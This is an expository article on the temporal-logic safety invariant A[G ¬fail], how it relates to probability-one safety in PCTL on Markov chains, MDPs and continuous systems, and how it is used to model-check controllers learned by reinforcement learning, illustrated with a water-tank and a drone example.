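# The safety invariant A[G ¬fail] in PCTL and its use in verifying learned controllers

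## Controllers, Markov chains and failure states

A safety invariant requires that a system never enter any of a chosen set of bad states. It is usually written A[G ¬fail] in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. A means "on every possible run", G means "at every moment of the run", and ¬fail means "the current state does not carry the label fail", so the formula is true of a system exactly when no possible run enters a failure state. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have checked such formulas by model checking, in which a program examines the states of a mathematical model of the system and determines whether the formula holds. The early applications were concurrent programs and network protocols. More recently, researchers have applied the same check to controllers produced by machine learning, whose rules nobody wrote down.

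A controller is the part of a machine that chooses what the machine does next. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets the controller act, scores the results with numerical rewards, and adjusts the weights of a neural network so that high scores become more common. A controller trained this way can work very well and still be hard to trust. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that tests can miss failures that occur only under rare conditions, and that small errors can add up over a long run because a controller's actions determine which situations it meets later. They therefore separate step-wise verification from multi-step verification. A step-wise check might establish that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. A multi-step check, such as verifying A[G ¬fail], determines whether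 the robot and its surroundings together can ever arrive at a collision.

A controller that closely matches good behaviour can still be unsafe, so it still needs to be checked. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small control networks and then edit them to agree with a table of optimal actions. In one run, the edits raised the agreement to 98.4% but made the controller violate a safety requirement. Model checking detected the violation, and one more round of edits fixed it.

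### States, actions and policies

A state describes everything the model tracks about the system at one moment. In Gross's models it is a list of integers, such as a position and a fuel level. An action is something the controller can do in a state. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and every action a available in s, a probability distribution Tr(s, a) over the next state. At each step, an action is chosen, and the next state is then drawn at random from the distribution for that action. Training also needs a reward for each state and action, but verification does not.

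The model assigns no probabilities to the choice of action. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call such a choice nondeterministic in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. They note that it can represent a controller's decision, the unknown behaviour of an environment, or detail that the modeller left out.

In a small example, the level of a water tank is L (low), M (medium), H (high) or F (overflow), and every run starts in L. The controller has two actions. "Fill" raises the level by one, or by two with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, but never beyond F. "Drain" lowers the level by one and is not available at L. Overflow is absorbing, which means that a tank in F stays there whatever the controller does. In one further state, H′, the water is high and the valve is stuck, and both actions lead to F.

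| State | Next state after "fill" | Next state after "drain" |
|---|---|---|
| L | M with probability 1 − ε, H with probability ε | not available |
| M | H with probability 1 − ε, F with probability ε | L |
| H | F | M |
| F | F | F |
| H′ | F | F |

A policy is the function that a controller computes. In the simplest case, it maps each state to one available action. When the controller is a neural network, the network typically takes the state as input and produces one number per action, and the policy picks the action with the largest number. If that action is not available, a fallback rule is needed. Gross's software takes the first available action in alphabetical order, so if a tank network gives "drain" the largest number at L, where draining is unavailable, the policy picks "fill". The policy being examined is the network together with that rule.

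Two policies for the tank differ only in state H. Both fill at L and drain at M, but at H the faulty policy fills and the repaired policy drains. The choice of action in F and H′ makes no difference.

Once a policy π makes every choice, only chance remains, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain: a model that gives each state exactly one distribution over next states. This is the induced chain. Its probability of moving from s to s′ is Tr(s, π(s))(s′), in words, the probability of s′ after the action that the policy takes in s. The two policies induce these chains:

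```
Faulty policy                    Repaired policy

L  --fill-->   M    1 − ε        L  --fill-->   M    1 − ε
L  --fill-->   H    ε            L  --fill-->   H    ε
M  --drain-->  L    1            M  --drain-->  L    1
H  --fill-->   F    1            H  --drain-->  M    1
F  --------->  F    1            F  --------->  F    1
H′ --------->  F    1            H′ --------->  F    1
```

In neither chain does any arrow lead into H′, so no run from L gets there.

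Some policies choose actions at random, taking action a in state s with probability π(s)(a). The induced chain then moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ π(s)(a) · Tr(s, a)(s′), as in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). If the tank's policy drained at H with probability 0.9 and filled otherwise, H would have an arrow to M with probability 0.9 and an arrow to F with probability 0.1.

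Other policies act on an observation of the state rather than the whole state, as in *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on policies for maintaining a network of bridges. A sensor that measures only the water level would give the same reading in H and H′, so the policy would have to take the same action in both. The chain still treats H and H′ as separate states, because what happens next depends on the valve, which the sensor does not measure.

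A policy may also use memory. Forejt and colleagues let the choice of action depend, in general, on the whole history of the run. This can make the induced chain infinite, since every history becomes a separate state. If the memory has only finitely many settings, including the current setting in the state makes the chain finite again.

### Paths and labels

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability, however small. A path of either tank chain may begin L, H, although that step has a probability of only one in a million. No path begins L, F, because the chains have no arrow from L to F. A state is reachable if some path from the initial state visits it.

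A labelling connects the model to the requirement by attaching to each state the names of the simple facts that are true in it, such as "goal" or "collision". Logicians call these names atomic propositions. A failure state is one labelled "fail", and in the tank only F has this label. The person who writes the requirement decides which states get the label, and a model checker treats only those states as harmful. If a spill on the floor matters but nobody has labelled it, the check does not cover spills.

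A failure state need not be final. Forejt and colleagues give a four-state example in which a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure or a risky one. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a state labelled "fail", from which the system can reset and try again. A single visit to that state violates A[G ¬fail], even if the system then resets and succeeds.

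### From CTL to PCTL

In *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1981) introduced computation tree logic (CTL), the source of the notation A[G ¬fail]. They wanted to generate the coordinating parts of concurrent programs automatically from a specification. The paper also described a model-checking algorithm, which they had already implemented at Harvard. CTL extended an earlier branching-time logic with the until operator (Emerson and Halpern, 1985, *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*).

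The tree in the name comes from unrolling a system from its initial state. The root is that state, its children are the possible next states, and so on without end. Each branch of the tree is a path. CTL describes the tree with two kinds of symbols, and they always come in pairs. A path quantifier comes first: A means "on all paths from here", and E means "on at least one path from here". A temporal operator follows and describes a single path:

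- X φ: φ holds in the next state.
- F φ: φ holds now or in some later state.
- G φ: φ holds now and in every later state.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that one.

The letter F thus denotes the tank's overflow level when it stands alone and the operator "eventually" when it precedes a formula. For the tank, E[F fail] means that overflow is possible, A[F fail] means that it is inevitable, and E[G ¬fail] means that at least one run avoids it for ever. Many authors omit the brackets and write AG ¬fail.

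*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) takes only the operators X and U as basic and defines F and G through abbreviations. E[F φ] stands for E[true U φ], and A[G φ] stands for ¬E[F ¬φ]. Applied to the safety formula, the second abbreviation turns "every state on every path is free of failure" into "there is no path to a failure state", which a search can check. The paper's models contain no probabilities, only states, labels and arrows, with at least one arrow out of every state. Erasing the probabilities on a Markov chain's arrows gives such a model.

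Often the numbers are the point. In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express requirements such as "after a request, the service follows within two seconds with probability at least 98%". PCTL keeps the temporal operators and replaces A and E by a probability operator P with a bound. Forejt and colleagues give its grammar in this form, where c is a label, k a number of steps, p a probability, and ⋈ one of ≤, <, ≥ and >:

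```
state formulas   φ ::= true | c | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p[ψ]
path formulas    ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false along a path. The operator P turns a path formula ψ into a state formula P⋈p[ψ], which is true in a state if the total probability of the paths from that state that satisfy ψ is within the bound. The probability of a finite path prefix is the product of its step probabilities, and this is also the probability of the set of all infinite paths that begin with that prefix. In an MDP, where no policy has yet fixed the actions, the bound must hold under every policy. Gross gives two examples for a robot. P≤0.01[F collision] means that the robot collides with probability at most 0.01. P≥0.99[¬collision U goal] means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal without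 colliding on the way.

This grammar has neither the operator G nor the quantifier A. Strictly, G cannot be defined in it, because the grammar has no negation for path formulas. Forejt and colleagues instead express P≥p[G φ] as the equivalent formula P≤1−p[F ¬φ]. The safety formula can be expressed without A, because on a finite Markov chain A[G ¬fail] is true in exactly the same states as P≥1[G ¬fail].

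### Invariants and monitors

*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) defines an invariant as a condition on single states that must hold in every reachable state. Its standard example is mutual exclusion, the rule that two programs never use a shared resource at the same time. In A[G ¬fail] the condition is ¬fail. The condition need not hold in unreachable states, so for runs from L it does not matter that H′ leads straight to overflow.

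Invariants are the simplest kind of safety property. Safety is usually summarised as "something bad never happens", an idea that Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, traces to Leslie Lamport in 1977. Formally, every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. For an invariant, the bad prefix is complete when the run reaches its first bad state, and that state alone is enough to recognise the violation. Other safety properties depend on the order of events. Baier and Katoen mention a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered the correct PIN. Whether a payout violates this property depends on what happened before it, so the payout state alone is not enough to recognise a violation.

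Take the requirement "never two alarms in a row", for a system in which some states carry the label "alarm". An alarm state is acceptable after a quiet state and a violation after another alarm state, so no condition on the original states expresses the requirement. A monitor variable solves the problem by carrying the relevant bit of history along. Let m be 0 if the current state is quiet, 1 if it has an alarm and the state before it had none, and 2 if two alarms in a row have occurred at any time so far. At the start, m is 1 if the initial state has an alarm and 0 otherwise. After that, each step updates it as follows:

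| m before the step | Next state is quiet | Next state has an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the run alarm, quiet, alarm, alarm, quiet, the values of m are 1, 0, 1, 2, 2. The states of the enlarged model are pairs (s, m), and every pair with m = 2 gets the label "fail". The original system satisfies "never two alarms in a row" exactly when the enlarged one satisfies A[G ¬fail].

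The policy does not read m, so the monitor does not change how it acts. Because each update of m has a single outcome, every path of the original model corresponds to exactly one path of the enlarged model, with the same probabilities. Forejt and colleagues use this construction, with a small automaton in place of m, for the requirement that a warning come before a shutdown. In the example here, the enlarged model has up to three times as many states as the original.

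In *Verifying Regular Properties*, Katoen (2019) states the general theorem that the construction works for every safety property whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. Some safety properties do not meet this condition. For example, a drinks machine should never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins, and a monitor for that rule has to track the difference between the two counts. If the difference can grow without limit, no finite set of values for m is enough. But if the machine stops accepting coins once coins outnumber drinks by fifty, 52 values are enough, one for each difference from 0 to 50 and one for the violation.

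## What A[G ¬fail] means and when it equals probability one

A[G ¬fail] is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part, ¬fail, is a claim about a single state. G ¬fail is a claim about a whole path ω, with states ω(0), ω(1), ω(2) and so on. The quantifier A turns it back into a claim about one state, the state in which the paths start. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the formal semantics are:

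```
s ⊨ fail          iff   s carries the label "fail"
s ⊨ ¬fail         iff   s does not carry the label "fail"
ω ⊨ G ¬fail       iff   ω(i) ⊨ ¬fail for every i ≥ 0
s ⊨ A[G ¬fail]    iff   ω ⊨ G ¬fail for every path ω with ω(0) = s
```

Positions start at 0, so a system that starts in a failure state violates the formula immediately. There is no last position, so the formula covers runs of every length. A model satisfies the formula if its initial state does. If a model has several initial states, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, reports a property as true only if it holds from all of them.

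In the tank example, A[G ¬fail] has these truth values:

| State | Faulty policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| L | false | true |
| M | false | true |
| H | false | true |
| F | false | false |
| H′ | false | false |

Under the repaired policy, a run can go from L to M or H, from M to L, and from H to M. No transition leads from these three states to any other state, and none of them is F, so every path from L avoids overflow. The false entry for H′ does not affect the verdict, because runs from L never reach H′.

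Under the faulty policy, the path L, H, F, F, … makes A[G ¬fail] false in L. This path begins with a rare double fill, but one failing path is enough to make the formula false, however unlikely the path is. The same chain also has the path L, M, L, M, …, which never overflows, so E[G ¬fail] is true in L and A[F fail] is false. Since A[G ¬fail] and A[F fail] are both false in L, neither is the negation of the other.

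### The same requirement in PCTL

In the grammar of the previous section, P replaces CTL's A and E, and *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) describes PCTL in the same way. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2009) instead adds P to A and E, so that PCTL contains all three. PRISM accepts both notations but distinguishes between them. Its *Non-probabilistic Properties* lists `A [ G x<=10 ]` as a CTL property, which contains no probability. If such a property is false, PRISM returns a path to a state that violates it.

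In PCTL without A, the safety requirement is P≥1[G ¬fail]. This is equivalent to P≤0[F fail] because every path satisfies exactly one of G ¬fail and F fail, so their probabilities add up to 1.

Some versions of the grammar define G using another operator. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) includes the "weak until" φ W ψ, which is true on a path if φ U ψ is true or φ holds forever. Since "false" is never true, G φ is short for φ W false.

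### Why the two versions agree on Markov chains

A[G ¬fail] requires every possible run to avoid fail, while P≥1[G ¬fail] requires the runs that avoid fail to have total probability 1. For invariants, these conditions are equivalent if the Markov chain has finitely or countably many states, even though a possible event can in general have probability 0. "Countably many" means that the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with the length of a queue that has no upper limit. *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2011) gives a short proof.

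Suppose first that A[G ¬fail] is true in a state s. Then no path from s visits a failure state, so the set of paths from s that satisfy F fail is empty. The empty set has probability 0, so P≤0[F fail] is true in s.

Now suppose that A[G ¬fail] is false in s. Then some path from s is in a failure state at some position n. Cut the path off there, which leaves a finite prefix s₀, s₁, …, sₙ with s₀ = s. Its probability is the product of its n step probabilities:

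```
Tr(s₀)(s₁) · Tr(s₁)(s₂) · … · Tr(sₙ₋₁)(sₙ)  >  0
```

Here Tr(s)(s′) is the chain's probability of moving from s to s′. A path contains only steps of positive probability, so the probability of the prefix is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is itself positive. (If n is 0, the run starts in failure and the prefix has probability 1.) Every path that begins with this prefix visits sₙ and fails, so the probability of F fail is at least that of the prefix. It is therefore above 0, and P≤0[F fail] is false in s.

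The argument depends on the prefix being finite, because a finite product of positive factors is always positive. An infinite product of positive factors can be 0, as with ½ · ½ · ½ · …. The probabilities of the failing prefixes need no positive lower limit. In an infinite chain they may come arbitrarily close to 0, but a single failing prefix is enough to make the probability of failure positive. For the faulty tank policy, one such prefix is L, H, F, which has probability ε · 1, or one in a million.

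The proof depends only on whether each probability is 0, so the tank verdicts would be the same if ε were one half or 10⁻³⁰. The verdict on the faulty policy changes at ε = 0, because double fills are then impossible and the water alternates between L and M, never reaching H, where the policy makes its mistake. Chatterjee and colleagues note that answers about probability 0 and 1 are less sensitive to errors in a model's numbers than computed probabilities are. This holds as long as the errors affect only the sizes of positive probabilities. A model that assigns probability 0 to something that can happen may lead to the wrong verdict, even if its other numbers are accurate.

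### "Eventually" behaves differently

The agreement between "on every path" and "with probability 1" does not extend to all of temporal logic. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a chain of two states. With probabilities filled in, it looks like this:

```
s  --->  s    1/2
s  --->  t    1/2
t  --->  t    1        (t carries the label "a")
```

The probability of still being in s after n steps is (½)ⁿ. The probability of staying in s forever is at most (½)ⁿ for every n, so it is 0, and P≥1[F a] is true in s. But s, s, s, … is a path, because each of its steps has probability ½, and it never visits t, so A[F a] is false in s. The chain reaches t almost surely (with probability 1), but not on all paths.

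The proof for invariants fails here because it requires cutting the path off at a finite prefix that already violates the property. No finite prefix of s, s, s, … violates F a, because the next step may still lead to t. Only the whole infinite path violates it, and the probability of that path is an infinite product.

Katoen, Song and Zhang turn this observation into a general classification. They apply the idea of a bad prefix to the whole tree of possible runs, with probabilities on its branches. A requirement on such trees is a safety property if every violation shows up within some finite depth. It is a liveness property if no finite part ever rules out success. P≥1[G a] is a safety property in this sense and P≥1[F a] is a liveness property. For the basic operators, the formulas with P compare with those of CTL as follows:

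| PCTL formula | CTL formula | True in the same states of every countable chain? |
|---|---|---|
| P≥1[X a] | A[X a] | yes |
| P>0[X a] | E[X a] | yes |
| P≥1[G a] | A[G a] | yes |
| P>0[F a] | E[F a] | yes |
| P≥1[F a] | A[F a] | no |
| P>0[G a] | E[G a] | no |

The faulty tank policy illustrates the last row. The path L, M, L, M, … exists, so E[G ¬fail] is true in L. But a run stays on that path only while no double fill occurs, and the probability of n fills without one is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0. P>0[G ¬fail] is therefore false.

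No CTL formula, however complicated, can express P≥1[F a]. Katoen proves this using a family of infinite chains that have the same transitions but different probabilities. In each chain, a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … moves up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p. From 1, the walker reaches 0 with probability 1 if p is at most one half, but with probability only 1/3 if p is 3/4. The truth of a CTL formula depends on which transitions exist and not on their probabilities, so it is the same in both cases. If "a" is the label of 0, however, P≥1[F a] is true at 1 in the first case and false in the second. If 0 is a failure state, A[G ¬fail] and P≥1[G ¬fail] are both false at 1 for every p below 1, because a single step down leads to failure.

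On finite chains, the CTL formula A[(E[F a]) W a] holds exactly when "a" happens with probability 1. It requires that on every path "a" remain possible until it happens. A later version of the lecture, Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, sketches the proof. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain enters a group of states that it cannot leave and keeps visiting every state in the group. If the chain can miss "a" with positive probability, it must be able to enter a group that doesn't contain "a" without having met "a" before. From then on "a" is impossible, which violates the formula. The walker with p = 3/4 shows why the chain has to be finite, since it can always still reach 0 but misses it with probability 2/3.

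A[F a] and P≥1[F a] also agree on every finite chain if A ranges only over strongly fair paths. A path is strongly fair if, for every state it visits infinitely often, it also visits each of that state's direct successors infinitely often. The path s, s, s, … is unfair because it never takes the step to t.

Fairness assumptions do not affect whether A[G ¬fail] holds. Any finite path to a failure state has a fair continuation, so excluding unfair paths does not remove the failure. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a violation by arguing that the failing run is unfair.

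### When some choices remain open

So far a policy has fixed every action. In an MDP the actions are still open, and there is no such thing as *the* probability of failure. Kwiatkowska (2014), in *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, makes the point that probabilities exist only once a policy has resolved the choices. That is why a bound in an MDP has to hold under every policy, and this includes policies that use memory or choose at random. For a lower bound, it is enough to examine the minimum probability over all policies. For an upper bound, it is enough to examine the maximum. Applied to the safety requirement, this gives three equivalent conditions:

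```
P≥1[G ¬fail] is true in s
the minimum probability of G ¬fail from s, over all policies, is 1
the maximum probability of F fail from s, over all policies, is 0
```

In PRISM, the query `Pmax=? [ F "fail" ]` computes the maximum probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a `fail` state. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, the program can also produce a policy that attains this maximum.

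The CTL version also applies to MDPs. A path of an MDP is a sequence of states in which every step has positive probability under at least one available action, and A[G ¬fail] requires that no path from s visit a failure state. If no path reaches failure, no policy can reach it, so the maximum probability of failure is 0. If some path does reach failure, removing its loops gives a path that visits each state at most once, so a memoryless policy can choose the action needed at each step. Under that policy, the probability of following the path up to the failure is a product of finitely many positive numbers, as before, so the maximum is above 0. This argument also assumes only that the state space is countable.

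The tank MDP violates the invariant because a policy that always fills takes the water from L to M to H to F. The repaired policy still satisfies the invariant in its own induced chain. Checking the whole MDP determines whether every possible controller is safe, and few interesting systems would pass. The induced chain is the right model for verifying one trained controller.

The MDP reading matters when choices remain even after the policy is in place. Suppose a human operator can open a second inlet to the tank at any time, and nobody knows how often the operator will do so. The model then leaves the operator's decision unresolved, without assigning it a probability, and A[G ¬fail] is true only if the controller prevents overflow whatever the operator does.

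Many neural networks for control end in a softmax, a function that converts the network's outputs into positive probabilities for all actions. If the policy samples its action from these probabilities, and every available action keeps a positive probability, then every step that is possible in the MDP is also possible in the induced chain, so the policy satisfies the invariant only if every other policy does too. In the tank example, training can make the probability of choosing "fill" at H arbitrarily small, but the invariant stays false until that probability is exactly 0. A common remedy is to have the deployed policy always take the most probable action.

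The two standards also coincide for invariants when the question is whether any safe policy exists. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some policy avoids failure with probability 1, then some policy avoids it on all paths. This does not hold for "eventually". The two-state chain offers no choices, so it has only one policy, which reaches t almost surely but not on all paths.

### Continuous states

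The proof for Markov chains relied on every step of a path having positive probability. If the states are real numbers, this assumption may not hold, and then the equivalence may not hold either. Consider a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0. At each step, noise replaces the state with a fresh draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], so the probability of landing in an interval equals the interval's length. Only the state 1/2 is labeled "fail".

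A single point has length 0, so each draw has probability 0 of being exactly 1/2. The event F fail occurs if at least one draw is exactly 1/2, so its probability is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0. Therefore P≥1[G ¬fail] is true.

The definition of a path has to change before A[G ¬fail] can be evaluated, because each individual step now has probability 0 and the old definition would leave the system with no paths. A natural replacement allows a step to any point in the support of the distribution. A real number is in the support if every open interval around it has positive probability, so here the support is all of [0, 1]. The sequence 0, 1/2, 0.3, … is then a path, and A[G ¬fail] is false. The failing prefix 0, 1/2 is finite, as in the proof, but its probability is 0.

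On continuous models, only one direction of the equivalence holds. If no path fails, the probability of failure is 0, because the noise lands in the support with probability 1 at every step. A proof that the system is safe almost surely therefore does not establish that it is safe on all paths.

Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *On the Connections Between PCTL and Dynamic Programming*, define PCTL for such systems without referring to single steps. They start from a stochastic kernel Q(x, B), the probability that the next state lies in the set B if the current state is x. In the example, Q(x, [0.4, 0.5]) is 0.1 for every x. A standard theorem turns the kernel into probabilities for sets of infinite runs, and the operator P then works as before. The logic has no A, and in the example its formulas would not distinguish a system that fails at 1/2 from one that has no failure states.

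How much the gap matters depends on the shape of the failure set. If every number strictly between 0.49 and 0.51 counts as failure, each draw fails with probability 0.02, and both versions of the requirement are false. More generally, the two versions agree if the failure set is open, meaning that all points close enough to a failure are also failures, and if the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state. Slightly shifted copies of any failing run then also fail, and together they have positive probability. A failure condition such as "the distance to the obstacle is below one metre" describes an open set, but one that singles out an exact value does not. The two versions also agree in a simulation that draws its noise from a finite list of fractions. If 1/2 is on the list, it has positive probability, so both versions are false.

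Some research on continuous systems defines an invariant by the almost-sure version. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) considers a safe set that is compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded. Let V(x) be the probability that a run from x stays in the safe set forever, where V is regular enough to attain a maximum m on that set. The paper proves that if m is above 0, there is a non-empty set of states from which the system is safe with probability 1.

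If the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one state, then m > 0, and the proof shows that m must be 1. It considers a state where V equals m. The value there is the average of V over the possible next states, counting those outside the safe set as 0. None of these values exceeds m, so the average can equal m only if the next state has value m with probability 1. The same holds at every later step, so the system almost surely never leaves the set of states where V = m. Since this set lies inside the safe set, the system almost surely stays safe forever from any state in it, which means m = 1.

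*Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) relates the difficulty of finding that region to absorbing subsets, which are parts of the safe set that the process never leaves once it is inside. The problem is trivial if there are none, but otherwise it can be extremely complicated, and in general no algorithm solves it exactly.

### What can have a probability

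In PCTL, A[G ¬fail] is a state formula. It is either true or false in a given state of a given model, so it has no probability. The operator P applies to path formulas such as G ¬fail, which can be true on some runs and false on others. The PRISM query for the probability of G ¬fail is `P=? [ G !"fail" ]`, where `!` means "not".

Some richer logics allow a state formula in place of a path formula. In the notation of Chatterjee and colleagues, a path satisfies a state formula if its first state does. All paths from s start in s, so the "probability" of A[G ¬fail] in s would be 1 if the formula is true there and 0 if it is false.

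Someone who reports that a controller "satisfies A[G ¬fail] with probability 0.99" probably means that G ¬fail has probability 0.99. On a countable Markov chain, A[G ¬fail] is then false. They might instead mean that they are 99% sure the model they checked correctly describes the machine. P cannot express that confidence, because it applies only to the probabilities of runs within one fixed model.

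A state formula can appear inside a P operator if a temporal operator precedes it. For example, P≥0.9[F P≥1[G ¬fail]] is well-formed. It is true in a state if, with probability at least 0.9, the system eventually reaches a state from which it almost surely never fails. The system may pass through failure states on the way, because the inner formula applies only from that state onward.

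## Choosing between the invariant and a bound on failure probability

A developer who wants a controller to avoid failure can require A[G ¬fail] or limit the probability of failure. Whether the invariant holds depends only on which transitions are possible. A reachability probability also depends on how probable they are and on the horizon, the number of steps the requirement covers. P[F≤k fail] is the probability of entering a failure state within k steps, and P[F fail] is the probability of ever entering one. Unlike the invariant, a requirement such as P≤0.001[F≤100 fail] involves choosing a limit and a horizon.

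### The faulty tank over different horizons

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a recursive formula for the bounded probability. With p(s, k) for the value of P[F≤k fail] in state s, it reads:

```
p(s, k) = 1                                 if s carries the label "fail"
p(s, 0) = 0                                 if s does not
p(s, k) = Σ Tr(s)(s′) · p(s′, k − 1)        otherwise, summing over all s′
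```

The faulty tank policy always goes from M to L and from H to F. So p(M, k) = p(L, k − 1) and p(H, k) = 1 for every k of at least 1. Putting both into the formula for L gives, for k of at least 2:

```
p(L, k)      =  ε + (1 − ε) · p(L, k − 2)
1 − p(L, k)  =  (1 − ε) · (1 − p(L, k − 2))
```

Every two steps therefore multiply the probability of having stayed safe by 1 − ε. A run of 100 steps contains 50 such pairs, so P[F≤100 fail] = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

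| Horizon in steps | Probability of overflow, starting from L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.993 |
| no limit | 1 |

A developer could correctly describe this controller as failing in one run out of 20,000 or as certain to fail eventually. The first overflow comes after about two million steps on average, which is a little under four years if a step takes a minute and the tank runs around the clock.

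The invariant is false for this policy regardless of the horizon. In the table, the probability of failure is already positive at two steps, and it cannot decrease as the horizon grows. In a chain with n states, a shortest path to failure has at most n − 1 steps, so if the probability of failure within n − 1 steps is exactly 0, it is 0 for all time.

With a shorter horizon, a probability of 0 means much less. Suppose the tank's software counted its steps and, through a programming error, opened the inlet fully at step 1,000. The repaired policy would then have P[F≤100 fail] = 0 but would still flood the floor on its first day. The step counter is part of the state, so this model has over a thousand states, and 100 steps are far too few to reach them all. The horizon should be at least as long as the system runs between resets, and the developer has to be sure that a reset returns the system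 to its initial state.

For the faulty tank, bounding P[F fail] without a horizon gives the same information as the invariant, because P[F fail] is 1 for every positive ε, even 10⁻³⁰. The probability without a horizon becomes useful when runs can end safely. Suppose an operator shuts the tank down for good with probability 0.01 each time the water is at L. The probability of ever overflowing is then 0.99ε / (0.01 + 0.99ε), which depends on ε and is about one in 10,000 when ε = 10⁻⁶.

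### What testing can show

Suppose a team that doesn't know about the fault tests the policy in 10,000 runs of 100 steps each. Each run contains up to 50 fills, so there are up to 500,000 chances for a double fill. The probability that none occurs is at least (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. So the team will probably see no failure, even though the controller is certain to overflow if it runs for long enough.

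A single run that overflows refutes the invariant, because it is a path to failure. The team would need about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overflow, but they can't know this number in advance because it depends on ε, which they are trying to discover. With ε = 10⁻¹² they would need 60 billion runs. Any finite number of clean runs is compatible with a sufficiently rare failure, so testing cannot establish the invariant.

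Clean runs do provide evidence for a probability bound. The same problem arises in medicine when a trial reports no cases of a complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero observed events do not justify a conclusion of zero risk to a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It also mentions the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on an event's probability after n independent trials without the event. For large n, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln 0.05 is about 3.

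For the 10,000 clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per run. The true value of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is below this limit, so the team's report would be correct and useful. However, the limit applies only to runs of 100 steps from L, so it doesn't cover failures at step 101 or later.

The choice of statistical method makes a large difference to the bound. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) describes two methods whose intervals contain the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level. The Clopper-Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution. For 10,000 runs without a failure, at 95% confidence, its upper end is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, a little higher than the rule of three gives because the method reserves half of the permitted error for the lower end. The Okamoto bound is simpler and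 gives an interval whose width depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level. Its upper end is about 0.014, nearly forty times as high, because the interval does not narrow when the observed failure rate is 0.

### Noise without limits

So far the invariant looks more demanding and more informative than a bound on failure probability, but for some systems no controller satisfies it.

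In this example, a drone flies between two walls 12 metres apart. At each step, its controller returns it to the centre line, and then a gust pushes it sideways by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of one metre. The drone fails if it is more than 6 metres from the centre line.

A normal distribution gives positive probability to every interval, however far from the mean. A gust of more than 6 metres has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so A[G ¬fail] is false. A better controller can't change this, because the gust comes after the correction. The invariant is also false for a worse controller that corrects only half of the deviation at each step and hits a wall roughly a hundred times as often. A bound on the failure probability distinguishes between the two controllers. Over 1,000 steps, the good controller fails with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which the developer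 can compare with a limit.

Ramponi and colleagues remark that, in general, a stochastic system that runs forever will almost surely leave any compact set at some time. As a rule of thumb this is right, but it has exceptions, and *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* gives the exact condition. It assumes that the safe set is compact and that the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state. Then there are only two possibilities:

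- The safe set contains a non-empty region that the system, once inside, almost surely never leaves.
- The probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every state. There are then a number of steps m and a factor ρ below 1 such that the probability of staying safe for n steps is at most ρ raised to the power ⌊n/m⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

For the drone, no part of the space between the walls is such a region, because a large enough gust can push the drone out of it. So the probability of staying safe forever is 0. But with m = 1 and ρ = 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, the probability of staying safe falls extremely slowly, and a drone flies for hundreds of millions of steps on average before it fails. The long-run probability is therefore correct but nearly useless, which is presumably why researchers on such systems tend to fix a horizon. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) notes that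 it is often impossible to keep the runs of a stochastic system bounded for all time. It calls a system bounded in probability if, for some number of steps K, the state stays within some distance M of the origin for all K steps with probability at least 1 − η, for a chosen η between 0 and 1.

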